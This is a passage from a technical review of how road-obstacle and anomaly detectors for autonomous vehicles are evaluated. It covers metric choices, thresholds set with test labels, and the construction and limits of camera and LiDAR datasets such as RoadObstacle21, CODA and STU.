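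LR, the method in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024), classifies whole segments instead. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and regions without naming them. SAM takes a grid of points on the image and returns segments at those points. LR represents each segment as 2,048 numbers and compares it with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, all from a test vehicle's recordings. If the five most similar obstacle examples are closer on average than the five most similar road examples, LR flags the whole segment. Its alarms therefore have clean outlines and few specks, which explains the high PPV.

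LR can't flag what SAM doesn't outline. Small obstacles may fall between the grid points, and LR then gives their pixels the same score as free road. According to Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, this happens to more than 5% of the obstacles in LostAndFound. This explains the FPR95 of 100%.

Mean F1 has no such requirement, since an overlooked obstacle counts as one more miss. If a detector found 60 of 100 obstacles and raised three false alarms, its F1 would be 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 40 + 3), or 74%. A score of 72.60% can therefore be the best in the table even if the detector overlooks a large share of the obstacles. An FPR95 of 100% exaggerates the problem, because nobody would run LR with a threshold that flags everything, but it shows that LR misses some obstacles at any usable threshold.

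The choice of metric can also favour one design over another. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) presents Mask2Anomaly, which scores masks (candidate regions that the network proposes) and suppresses alarms in regions such as sky or vegetation. On RoadObstacle21, its FPR95 was 0.20%, hardly better than the 0.24% of DenseHybrid, a pixel-based method, but its mean F1 was 69.8%, against 50.7%. Nayal and colleagues object that one wrong mask adds many false pixels. All of these pixels count in a pixel score, but in a component score the mask is a single false alarm, whatever its size.

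UEM's component scores also vary between papers. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues report a mean F1 of 67.2% for UEM on RoadObstacle21, while the later survey reports 43.3%, although the average precision is practically the same in both. Using the higher F1 score would reduce LR's lead from 35 percentage points to 11. The survey also reports a higher sIoU and a much lower PPV for UEM. A lower threshold could cause this, because it would cover more of each obstacle but also flag more of the road.

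### A threshold chosen with the answers

Unlike average precision and FPR95, component scores require an operating threshold. By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the threshold that gives each detector its highest pixel F1 (the same as the Dice coefficient) on the test set. Calculating pixel F1 requires the test labels, and a vehicle on the road doesn't have labels for what it sees. The component scores therefore show what a detector could achieve if somebody had already found a good threshold for it.

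Chan and colleagues' own formula uses one threshold for the whole dataset, but *Prior2Former* (2025) describes the official procedure as choosing the best threshold separately for each image. A per-image threshold would be even more generous, because it would hide differences in score scale between images.

A default threshold is useful because most detectors output only scores, often on different scales, so a fixed threshold such as 0.5 would be arbitrary. Chan and colleagues checked whether choosing the threshold by pixel F1 puts some detectors at a disadvantage in the component scores. For most of the methods they checked, the default came close to the best possible mean F1, and the largest shortfall was 4.1 percentage points. The benchmark's creators encourage teams to submit their own finished masks instead of using the default.

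This check shows that the default threshold is reasonably fair, but not that a developer could find an equally good one without the test labels. It also suggests that small changes can matter, since moving the threshold by no more than 0.05 would have raised the mean F1 of maximized entropy on RoadAnomaly21 by 2.8 points.

Developers could choose the threshold on separate labelled images, as they usually do for other settings. SegmentMeIfYouCan provides only 10 such images for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21, and Chan and colleagues advise against tuning detectors on them because they don't represent the test data. The road inpainting detector had a mean F1 of 61.6% on RoadObstacle21's 30 labelled images but 40.2% on the test set, even though the software chose the best threshold for each set. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues note that the threshold with the best pixel F1 doesn't always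 give the best segments.

### Deleting small alarms

In another step that relies on the labels, the default procedure deletes all predicted components smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 before counting. This is meant to reduce false alarms, and the effect is large on RoadObstacle21. The table gives false alarms at an overlap limit of 0.50.

| Detector | False alarms with filter | False alarms without filter | Mean F1 with filter | Mean F1 without filter |
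|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 158 | 758 | 54.2% | 30.3% |
| SynBoost | 363 | 1,432 | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| Road inpainting | 586 | 4,789 | 40.2% | 9.3% |

SynBoost and road inpainting have practically equal mean F1 scores with the filter, but without it SynBoost's score is twice as high as road inpainting's. The filter hardly affects the number of missed obstacles. Maximized entropy misses 177 with or without it, while road inpainting misses 131 with it and 127 without it.

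On RoadAnomaly21, the filter makes almost no difference to most methods. But for an ensemble, which flags disagreement between several networks, removing the filter raises the number of false alarms from 1,511 to more than 1.5 million in 100 images.

Filtering out specks is sensible, and a real system might do it too, but the choice of size is a problem. Chan and colleagues say they based the limits on the smallest true components, and that they disclose the step because it uses knowledge of the ground truth. Yet by their figures, the smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 18 pixels and the smallest anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 covers 122, both well below the limits.

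If a detector outlined the 18-pixel obstacle perfectly, the filter would delete the prediction and the benchmark would count a miss. A less accurate prediction of 50 pixels would pass the filter, but its sIoU would be at most 18 / 50, or 0.36, so the obstacle would count as found at no more than three of the eleven overlap limits.

On a vehicle, a size filter also limits the distance at which the detector can warn. An obstacle that covers 200 pixels at 50 metres covers only about 50 at 100 metres. If the obstacle were slightly further away, the filter would delete even a perfect detection of it. A developer has to weigh this loss of range against the hundreds of specks the filter removes.

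### Choosing a threshold without the test labels

*Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) proposes the Maximal Detection Margin (MDM), which rewards detectors that work over a wide range of thresholds. MDM is the length of the longest unbroken range of thresholds, between 0 and 1, over which a measure such as F1 stays above a chosen minimum. The paper compares its own detector, also called Maskomaly, with maximized entropy on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images that partly overlaps with RoadAnomaly21.

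| Detector | AP | MDM for F1 above 60% | MDM for F1 above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 79.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Maskomaly | 70.9% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Maskomaly, optimised settings | 80.8% | 62.6% | 20.8% |

Maximized entropy has a higher average precision than standard Maskomaly, but its F1 stays above 60% over only a quarter of the threshold scale, compared with two-thirds for Maskomaly. Optimised settings raise Maskomaly's average precision by almost ten points but make it less tolerant of a badly chosen threshold.

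MDM measures something that matters in practice, but as with AUTC, a developer could improve it just by rescaling the scores. MDM also doesn't show where the good range lies, because finding it requires labels.

LR avoids tuning by flagging a segment whenever the evidence for an obstacle is at least as strong as the evidence for free road, which is still a threshold, fixed at a ratio of 1. The rule ignores how rare obstacles are. If one segment in a hundred were an obstacle, and the ratio compared true probabilities, the ratio would have to exceed 99 before an obstacle was the more likely explanation. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overestimates the likelihood of obstacles, and defend it on safety grounds. Adding obstacle examples to the reference set would also make LR flag more, because the nearest ones can only get closer to a given segment.

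Another approach is to set the threshold using only normal data, which is much easier to collect. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection Using Model of Normality* (2020) averages the features of anomaly-free images, measures how far each image is from this average and derives a threshold from the distances. A few odd images among the normal ones can distort the threshold.

*U-Flow* (2022) instead sets the threshold from a statistical estimate of the number of false alarms. On the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, this automatic threshold was almost always very close to the one an evaluator with access to the labels would have chosen. Where the two differed most, the results were still nearly the same. The detector raised six alarms on products labelled flawless, and four of those alarms marked real defects.

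These results may not carry over to roads. Factory cameras photograph the same product under steady lighting. Chan and colleagues warn that cracks and leaves on the road can trigger false alarms, and that a detector can mistake gravel or a wet surface for an anomaly. A threshold set using recordings of dry summer roads could cause constant alarms in autumn, so the normal recordings would have to include such conditions.

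It also matters whether the developer counts pixels or components. Suppose the threshold allows alarms on 0.1% of normal road pixels, or about 780 pixels in the two-million-pixel image. These could form one large patch or fifteen separate components, all big enough to survive the 50-pixel filter. For a warning system, it would make more sense to run the detector on many hours of driving without obstacles, count the false components and raise the threshold until their number is tolerable. That would limit needless alarms, but the developer would still need labelled obstacles to measure how many the detector misses at that threshold.

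## Where does ground truth for unknown objects in camera images come from?

To count misses, an evaluator needs images containing unknown objects, with labels that mark exactly where they are. Ordinary driving datasets contain few such objects and have no class for them. Researchers have therefore placed objects on real roads, collected photographs from the web, pasted objects into existing images, left known classes out of training and built scenes in a simulator. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead searched existing driving recordings for unusual objects.

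| Dataset | Origin of the unknown objects | Test images | Kinds of unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Placed on real roads | 1,203 | 9 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on real roads | 327 | 31 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | 26 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into real images | 1,000 | 12 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Known classes left out of training | 810 | 3 |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 1,500 | 250 individual objects |
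| CODA | Found in recorded driving | 1,500 | 34, including odd examples of common classes |

All of these datasets are narrow compared with what a fleet could encounter. Chan and colleagues say that RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 are not close to covering every type of anomaly, and that a good result on them is not enough to certify a system for real roads.

### Objects placed on real roads

To make the LostAndFound dataset, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (*Lost and Found*, 2016) chose objects that might turn up on a road, such as a pallet, a tyre, a football and a toy car. They filmed them from an approaching car with a stereo camera, which takes two views at once so that software can calculate distances. They labelled every tenth frame of the 112 video sequences, 2,104 frames in all, outlining the obstacles precisely and the free road only roughly. According to *Perception Datasets for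 Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the recordings come from the Stuttgart area and typically show housing areas, car parks and industrial estates.

Objects physically placed in a scene have natural shadows and lighting, and the camera records them from a car's usual height. The main weakness of LostAndFound is repetition. Chan and colleagues found that some frames are nearly identical, with the same obstacles at about the same distance. A detector that misses a crate in one frame will probably miss it in a nearly identical one, so the 1,203 frames amount to far fewer independent tests.

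The number of object types in the test frames is also unclear. Chan and colleagues count 9 types and 13 scenes. Pinggera and colleagues list 1,068 test frames from 5 locations, showing 35 objects, 9 of which don't appear in the training frames. For the whole dataset, Pinggera and colleagues count 13 scenarios and 37 obstacle types, while *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* gives 42 types. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, also mention nine previously unseen objects in the test part. If Chan and colleagues counted only these nine, the test frames are more varied than the table suggests.

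RoadObstacle21 has fewer images than LostAndFound but more variety. It includes 105 images from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, which were collected to cover a wider range of road surfaces and objects because LostAndFound's streets resemble those in Cityscapes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* describes the scenery in LostAndFound and Cityscapes as very different, but both datasets come from the same camera set-up, which makes LostAndFound easier for a network trained on Cityscapes.

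Chan and colleagues added 222 new images. They placed stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and other objects on gravel, brick, cracked asphalt and wet roads, sometimes at night or with snow around. Images of the same scene show the obstacle at noticeably different distances. All the photographs come from Switzerland and Germany, and the researchers acknowledge a strong European bias in the streets and objects. They also recorded 85 images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, when a driver might most want a warning, but left them out of their experiments because they differ too much from the training data.

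Researchers cannot safely place a sofa on a busy motorway to test a detector. Shoeb and colleagues attribute the simple scenes in current datasets to such safety requirements. In RoadObstacle21, road surrounds every obstacle, so none is half hidden behind a parked car. LostAndFound includes some moving obstacles, but Shoeb and colleagues still consider movement and occlusion largely missing from this field.

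### Photographs from the web

For RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues collected openly licensed photographs of unstaged street scenes, each with at least one anomaly, such as an animal or an unfamiliar vehicle. They started from the older RoadAnomaly set of 60 images, removed poor photographs and those without a clear road scene, corrected labels and added 68 new images. The images come from many countries, and each shows a different place.

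With 26 types in 100 images, however, there are only about four images per type, so a detector that fails on one type can lose several percentage points. The collection can include only what people chose to photograph and upload, although the researchers call it a random sample of suitable web images. A photo of an elephant on a road is more likely to end up online than one of a strip of torn tyre.

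The photographs also differ from a car's view. Shoeb and colleagues excluded the older RoadAnomaly from their survey because its cameras often stood at a different height and angle from those in Cityscapes. A network can give high anomaly scores to an ordinary road because the perspective is unfamiliar, and this would count as a failure to recognise the road. That penalty may be unfair, since a vehicle's camera is fixed.

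### Pasted and simulated objects

Labelling pasted objects takes almost no work, since whoever inserts an object knows which pixels it covers. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* creates Fishyscapes Static by pasting cutouts from Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs, into street scenes from Cityscapes. The cutouts come from 12 classes that don't occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. Software chooses their size and position at random, but places mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. About 2.4% of the evaluated pixels are anomalous, roughly twenty times the share among all pixels in RoadObstacle21.

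The software also adds artificial fog to some of the street scenes. The original Cityscapes photographs are public, and without fog the pasted object would be the only difference between a test image and its original, so a participant could cheat by comparing the two.

Even with the fog, a detector may respond to the pasting itself. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* lists cues that can give a pasted object away, including wrong lighting, unnatural edges and colour fringes that don't match the rest of the photograph. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (2024) makes the same criticism. Fishyscapes adjusts the cutouts to look more like Cityscapes images, but leaves out steps that require a 3D model, such as adapting the shadows.

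Fishyscapes includes two other datasets as safeguards. One contains real images from LostAndFound. A detector that does well on pasted objects and badly on real ones may have learned to spot the pasting. The other, Fishyscapes Web, was designed to change every three months. A script searches the internet for recently uploaded pictures of objects with a transparent background, softens their edges, adjusts their brightness and colours, and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes. The benchmark can then run detectors on images created after the detectors were submitted.

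Simulation can add unknown objects without a visible seam between them and the background. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* creates the StreetHazards dataset by inserting 3D models into streets in the driving simulator CARLA, which then renders the light and shadows for the whole scene. According to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the 1,500 test images in StreetHazards contain 250 different anomalous objects, far more than any of the real datasets.

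A simulator can also produce labelled video cheaply. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* presents 120,000 simulated frames in 200 sequences, with 21 types of object placed ahead of the vehicle in seven virtual towns. Unlike single photographs, video can be used to measure how quickly a detector responds.

But the rest of the image is artificial too. Chan and colleagues argue that synthetic data is neither realistic nor representative of what can happen on a road. A good result on StreetHazards shows that a detector can distinguish unfamiliar computer-generated objects from familiar ones. A separate test on real images is needed to show whether it can do the same with real objects.

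### Unusual objects in existing recordings

BDD-Anomaly takes its images and labels from the existing driving dataset BDD100K. It puts every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train in the test set, leaving 6,280 images for training and 910 for validation. These objects are therefore real, appear where they normally would, and are shown in snow, rain and darkness as well as in clear weather.

BDD-Anomaly has only three unknown classes, and they are unknown only to a network trained on its particular selection of images. Most segmentation networks are trained on Cityscapes, where all three are ordinary classes. Such a network should recognise a bicycle, but BDD-Anomaly would count that as a miss. Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on BDD-Anomaly for this reason and because they found several labelling mistakes in it.

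Li and colleagues looked for objects that are unusual in practice. An object qualified for CODA if it blocked or was about to block a possible path of the vehicle, and if it was either outside the common classes or an odd example of one of them. This is closer to an edge case than most definitions in the field, because it requires some relevance to driving. The largest part of CODA comes from ONCE, a collection of about one million scenes recorded in China. Since nobody could inspect them all, the researchers used software to narrow them down:

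1. It removes the ground from the LiDAR data and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It draws a box around each object in the camera image, ignoring those that are very small or far away.
3. A segmentation network discards boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and vegetation.
4. A detector trained on millions of similar scenes discards the common objects it recognises.

About a tenth of the scenes remained. People then examined these and kept 1,057, roughly 0.1% of the original million. The researchers took another 443 scenes from two smaller datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, starting from existing labels of uncommon objects. In total, CODA contains 5,937 labelled objects.

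The search determines what the dataset can contain. To check it, Li and colleagues ran it on the KITTI scenes, which they had chosen without it. The search found 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones when a box had to overlap the labelled one by at least 0.5 to count as correct. With a limit of 0.3, it found 64% and 40%. Annotators added overlooked objects in the scenes they kept, but they would never have seen a scene if the search had missed its only unusual object.

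The fourth step also makes the dataset harder for detectors similar to the one used for filtering, because it keeps what that detector failed to recognise. One detector that Li and colleagues tested had an average recall of 12.8% on all of CODA and 10.2% on the ONCE part, and they too attribute the greater difficulty of this part to the search.

Most objects in CODA are traffic cones, barriers and other traffic equipment, which are common near roadworks. The labels are boxes instead of pixel outlines and cover only objects that met the criteria. If a detector correctly found every object in a scene, many of its detections would therefore be counted as false alarms. For this reason, Li and colleagues report recall and leave out average precision, so CODA is of little use for measuring false alarms.

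### Unknown according to which list?

An object counts as unknown in these datasets if it belongs to none of the classes on a chosen list, usually the 19 in the standard Cityscapes evaluation. A different list can therefore change which objects are unknown. CODA takes its common classes from SODA10M, another driving dataset, which has only six: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. Traffic signs therefore count as novel in CODA, although Cityscapes has a class for them.

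The list also doesn't indicate how dangerous an object is. Huang and colleagues give a trash bin as an example of an object whose category makes it an anomaly, so even a bin at the kerb would count. They prefer to call a fallen tree across the road an obstacle rather than an anomaly, because trees belong to the known class "vegetation".

Class boundaries can also be unclear. Chan and colleagues give the example of cars, vans and rickshaws, where it is hard to say when a vehicle stops being a car. Their rules for RoadAnomaly21 allow three labels: "not anomaly" for anything that fits a Cityscapes definition, "anomaly" for anything that clearly belongs to none of the 19 classes, and "void" for ambiguous cases. A strict labeller and a cautious one could therefore label the same rickshaw differently.

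RoadAnomaly21 counts rickshaws, jet skis and carriages as anomalies. Detectors designed for anomalies did worse on such vehicles than on the other categories, probably because a rickshaw has wheels, a body and a place in traffic, which makes it easy to classify as a "car" or "motorcycle". Some of these errors result as much from the labellers' choice of what to count as an anomaly as from the detector's failure to recognise one.

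RoadObstacle21 counts any object on the road as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known, so labelling doesn't require deciding which objects are unknown. This is closer to what a vehicle needs. However, Chan and colleagues included only obstacles that would also qualify as anomalies, so the dataset can't show whether a detector that looks for unknown objects would miss a known one.

Pinggera and colleagues created LostAndFound to test a method that detects obstacles by their three-dimensional shape, so it made sense to label children and bicycles as obstacles. Later researchers used the same labels to test detectors of unknown objects, although "person" and "bicycle" are Cityscapes classes. A detector that correctly recognised a child as a person, and so gave the child a low anomaly score, would get a worse result than one that gave the child a high score. The labels were also inconsistent,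 because other people in the images did not count as anomalies.

Chan and colleagues therefore created LostAndFound-NoKnown, which leaves out images that have invalid labels or show children or bicycles as obstacles. This reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043, the obstacle components from 1,864 to 1,709, and the obstacle types from nine to seven. Papers that say only "LostAndFound" may refer to either version.

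LostAndFound includes flat objects that a car can safely drive over, such as a thin piece of wood. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects lower than 5 centimetres as harmless and ignored them in their own results. A detector of unknown objects is still correct when it finds the piece of wood, even though the wood is not an edge case.

### What the void label hides

The void label also covers things that are not on the list but shouldn't count as anomalies. In RoadAnomaly21, these include street lights, mountains and water in the background. Flagging them doesn't lower a detector's score, even though a vehicle that stopped for each of these false alarms would be unusable.

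About 4% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 are void, compared with 61% in RoadObstacle21 and 85% in LostAndFound-NoKnown, both of which score only the road.

Void regions in Cityscapes further complicate the meaning of "unknown". The training images include these pixels, but the network doesn't learn a class for them, so an object outside the 19 classes can still resemble something in the training data. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* excludes these pixels from Fishyscapes Static because they may be borderline cases.

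The same paper also trains a "void classifier" that treats the void regions of Cityscapes as examples of unknown objects, in the hope that real unknown objects will look similar. Chan and colleagues later compared it with the simplest method they tested, which relies on the segmentation network's own uncertainty. The void classifier's average precision was about nine percentage points higher on RoadAnomaly21, but more than six points lower on RoadObstacle21, where the task is to find small obstacles on unfamiliar roads.

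### Checking labels and keeping them secret

At least three people reviewed every labelled image in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. For CODA, software suggested a class for each object, an annotator corrected the class and the box, and two other annotators checked the result. Such reviews can catch a missed obstacle or a sloppy outline. They are less useful for deciding whether a rickshaw counts as a car, because reviewers who follow the same unclear rule can agree on an arbitrary answer.

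Researchers have also relabelled older datasets. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* did this for part of LostAndFound, because the original labels cover only obstacles and road and so can't show whether a detector raises false alarms on buildings or trees. It labelled the whole image, removed the sequences with children and bicycles, and thinned out the repetitive ones. This left 100 public images and 275 for testing, taken from different locations. The set is small, but it allows a stricter test than the original labels did.

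Even a perfect label loses its value for evaluation if developers can train on it. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* gives the example of two public sets of images, one normal and one with anomalies. A developer could train a network to tell these two sets apart, and it would get an excellent score without being able to recognise any other anomaly.

Fishyscapes therefore keeps most of its test images secret, and participants submit a program for the organisers to run. SegmentMeIfYouCan publishes its test images but withholds the labels, and participants submit their predictions. Publishing the images is easier for everyone but protects less against tailoring, since anybody can look at the 100 images in its RoadAnomaly21 dataset, see which kinds of object occur and even outline them by hand. Chan and colleagues, who created SegmentMeIfYouCan, acknowledge that researchers could still tailor their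 methods to the benchmark.

Keeping the test labels secret also limits honest researchers to the metrics that the organisers calculate. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, wanted to report the overlap between predicted and true regions on RoadAnomaly21, but without the test labels they could do so only on the ten public validation images.

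### Is an object still unknown to a model that has seen it?

Withheld labels prevent a developer from training on the test set, but not on similar objects. Researchers call such training outlier exposure when it is deliberate, and both maximized entropy and UEM use objects from COCO for it. SegmentMeIfYouCan allows any such data as long as its labels differ from the Cityscapes classes.

Outlier exposure has a large effect. Shoeb and colleagues trained a segmentation network on top of DINOv2, a model that had learned general visual features from a huge number of unlabelled images. They measured the network's uncertainty about each pixel's class with and without outlier exposure.

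| | AP without outlier exposure | AP with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **RoadObstacle21** | 42.7% | 81.5% |
| **LostAndFound-NoKnown** | 36.9% | 85.4% |

The network's accuracy on the ordinary classes fell by about two percentage points. In the same survey, the six detectors with the best average precision on RoadObstacle21 all used outlier exposure.

Shoeb and colleagues question whether objects are still unknown after such training, and worry that a detector may learn the examples it has seen and fail on truly new obstacles. In Fishyscapes Static, for example, all 12 object classes also occur in COCO, so a detector trained with pasted COCO objects may be tested on the same kinds of object, pasted in much the same way. Shoeb and colleagues left this dataset out of their survey because it resembles outlier exposure. They also note that there is little research on how the choice of training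 objects affects the results, which matters when the test sets contain so few types.

The defence of outlier exposure is that the detector learns something more general, such as what makes an object stand out from its surroundings. The results on RoadObstacle21 partly support this, since its photographs contain no pasted objects. But its stuffed toys and other everyday items are fairly similar to objects in COCO, so the results can't show how well the detector would handle stranger objects.

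Reichard and colleagues built Clipomaly on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the web. They fine-tuned CLIP on Cityscapes. Clipomaly measures how well the names of the known classes fit each part of an image. Where no name fits clearly better than the others, it marks the region as unknown. It then searches a dictionary for a suitable word, or takes suggestions from another network, and adds the best match to its list of classes.

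On the older RoadAnomaly set, the version of Clipomaly with the additional network had an average precision of 84.7%, compared with 82.4% for UNO, the best earlier method in the comparison that didn't use outlier exposure. Clipomaly's FPR95 was worse, at 14.9% against UNO's 9.2%.

Reichard and colleagues say their method uses no data on unknown objects. They acknowledge that CLIP's training data covered a great variety of concepts, but point out that it included no images labelled as anomalies. In this view, "unknown" means outside the list of known classes. This definition is practical because nobody has to search through billions of training images. It is also hard to avoid, since pretraining is not new. Almost all the detectors that Li and colleagues tested on CODA started from networks pretrained to classify images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes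 many kinds of animals.

On the opposite view, an object isn't unknown to a model that can name it. Half of the images in RoadAnomaly show animals, and CLIP was presumably trained on many captioned pictures of the same species. When Clipomaly flags a cow, it is detecting a familiar animal that is missing from a list of 19 classes. Even though the labels are withheld, the test images may have been part of a model's training data, because RoadAnomaly21 consists of openly licensed photographs that anyone could download.

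A detector that can already recognize cows is useful in a vehicle, so there is no reason to ban pretrained models from these benchmarks. But their scores measure how well they find things that people have often photographed and described. The scores are weaker evidence of how well the models would detect objects that are new to the world, as e-scooters once were. Testing that would require photographs of kinds of object that appeared only after the model's training data ended, and the test would have to be repeated for each new generation of models.

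## How does testing change for LiDAR, separate objects and mixed known and unknown classes?

The most widely used camera benchmarks mark where unknown objects are, but they rarely separate individual objects or label the known classes around them. Newer benchmarks add these labels, and some use LiDAR scans instead of photographs.

### Unknown objects in LiDAR scans

The easiest way to test a LiDAR detector is to withhold some known classes during training, as BDD-Anomaly does for cameras. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) does this with nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, two datasets of labelled driving scans. This limits the unknown objects in the test to classes that the datasets already label.

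For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) placed chairs, ladders, umbrellas, stuffed animals and other objects on real roads. Their car carried eight cameras and a LiDAR sensor with 128 laser beams. On a quiet road, two spotters watched for traffic, a third person put the object down and a driver recorded it while driving at no more than 50 kilometres an hour. If another car approached, they stopped recording and removed the object. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences this way. The other two show objects already on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway.

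A network trained on SemanticKITTI produced initial labels for the surroundings. Three annotators corrected them and marked each point as "inlier", "outlier" or "unlabeled", which took about six hours per scene. To keep the test objects unknown, the researchers chose ones that did not appear in the miscellaneous categories of the training data. The dataset has 1,960 scans for validation and 8,022 for testing. A scan typically contains about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to unknown objects.

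The annotators labelled objects up to 150 metres away, but the benchmark scores only the nearest 50 metres because the SemanticKITTI training labels stop there. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs 48 metres to stop even when braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, so the test is of little use for assessing motorway driving. It also excludes objects with fewer than five LiDAR points.

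The researchers report two object scores in addition to the usual point scores. An object counts as found if a predicted object overlaps it with an IoU above 50%.

- Unknown quality (UQ) = mean IoU of found objects × found / (found + missed)
- Panoptic quality (PQ) = mean IoU of found objects × found / (found + ½ missed + ½ false alarms)

They adapted five camera methods to LiDAR. All values are percentages.

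| Method | What raises the anomaly score | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | UQ | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Three networks disagree | 86.7 | 58.1 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Void classifier | The point resembles unlabelled training objects | 86.0 | 78.6 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 6.9 |
| MaxLogit | The strongest class output is weak | 84.5 | 81.5 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| RbA | No known class claims the point | 66.4 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
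| MC dropout | Repeated runs with random parts switched off disagree | 61.5 | 82.4 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

MaxLogit has the best UQ and the worst PQ because PQ penalizes false alarms and UQ does not. For every 100 unknown objects, MaxLogit finds 26 and raises about 2,300 false alarms, while the ensemble finds 17 and raises about 200, with the false alarms estimated from the published ratios. PQ is the more useful score for a warning system, although neither detector would be usable in one.

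The low AP values partly reflect how rare the unknown points are, since random guessing would score about 0.08%. The ensemble's AP drops from 8.5% for points 10 to 20 metres away to 0.03% for points 40 to 50 metres away. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the networks often confidently mistook large unknown objects for pedestrians or vehicles. A car might still brake for a chair that it mistakes for a vehicle, but the chair would still count as missed in these scores.

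Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) report in *DriveOSS* that STU was recorded only in clear daytime conditions. Their own dataset adds night, cloud, rain and snow. It contains 12,661 LiDAR scans with matching images from six cameras, divided into 19 sequences of normal driving and 33 with unknown objects. Some of the unknown objects were already there, and the team placed others, including cardboard boxes, shopping carts and fallen signs.

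Under the labelling rule, anything outside the 19 known classes counts as an outlier if it is on or right next to the drivable surface. Permanent fixtures away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters, are ignored. This brings the labels closer to what matters for driving, but it also means a detector can flag these fixtures without penalty. A second annotator checked each sequence.

Bad weather affects the results less than the dataset's variety suggests. Clear-weather scans contain 77% of the unknown points in the test set, so they dominate any score that pools all points.

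Yan and colleagues tested 26 combinations of a segmentation network and an anomaly score. LIDO, a network designed for LiDAR anomalies, had the best AUROC (91.7%) and FPR95 (32.7%), but an AP of only 4.4%. RbA on the Mask4Former3D network had the best AP (12.6%), but an FPR95 of 100%.

Adding camera images didn't reliably help. Mask4Former3D's mean IoU (IoU averaged over the known classes) rose from 35.0% to 48.4% in normal scenes but fell from 31.1% to 28.5% in the test scenes with unknown objects. In those test scenes, its AUROC also fell for all five anomaly scores. A second network improved slightly on the known classes in both kinds of scene, but its AUROC rose for only three of the five anomaly scores.

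### Camera methods scored on LiDAR labels

Nekrasov and colleagues also tested four camera-only methods. They ran them on front-camera images from the STU validation set and scored them at the LiDAR points within the camera's view.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseHybrid | 87.1% | 76.4% | 26.6% |
| RbA | 89.6% | 75.2% | 37.1% |
| UNO | 89.5% | 62.3% | 37.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 90.5% | 78.1% | 36.4% |

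Mask2Anomaly has the best AUROC but the worst FPR95. All four FPR95 values are far higher than on the usual camera benchmarks. For example, Sodano and colleagues report an FPR95 of about 2% for UNO on RoadAnomaly21.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, the camera methods were trained on Cityscapes, whose labelling conventions differ from SemanticKITTI's. Car parks and the backs of traffic signs are unlabelled in Cityscapes but count as normal in SemanticKITTI, so a camera method that flags them as anomalies gets false positives. Second, the LiDAR points don't line up exactly with the camera pixels, particularly near the edges of the image.

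Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. FPR95 is especially sensitive to misalignment. If an object has 40 LiDAR points and three project onto road pixels beside it, 7.5% of its points get the road's low anomaly score. If that happened to most objects, finding 95% of the unknown points would require a threshold low enough to flag much of the road.

The high FPR95 values therefore don't show that the methods fail on STU's objects. The methods' AP is well above the 6.9% that the best LiDAR method reached on the validation set, although that method was scored in all directions, not only to the front.

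### Telling neighbouring objects apart

*OoDIS* labels each unknown object separately in three existing image sets: RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes LostAndFound. In RoadAnomaly21, the number of labelled items rises from 262 connected components to 739 objects, partly because dozens of sheep in a flock can touch in the image. In RoadObstacle21, it rises from 388 to 557. Some of that increase may come from extra photographs, since *OoDIS* uses 412 test images and Chan and colleagues evaluated 327.

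The main metric is instance average precision, which ranks predicted objects instead of pixels. A detector gives each predicted object a confidence score. The evaluator chooses an IoU limit, matches predictions to true objects and calculates AP over all confidence thresholds. The final score is the mean over ten limits:

instance AP = (AP50 + AP55 + … + AP95) / 10

AP50 is the average precision at an IoU threshold of 50%. The evaluation includes objects as small as 10 pixels, and a small object counts as much as a large one.

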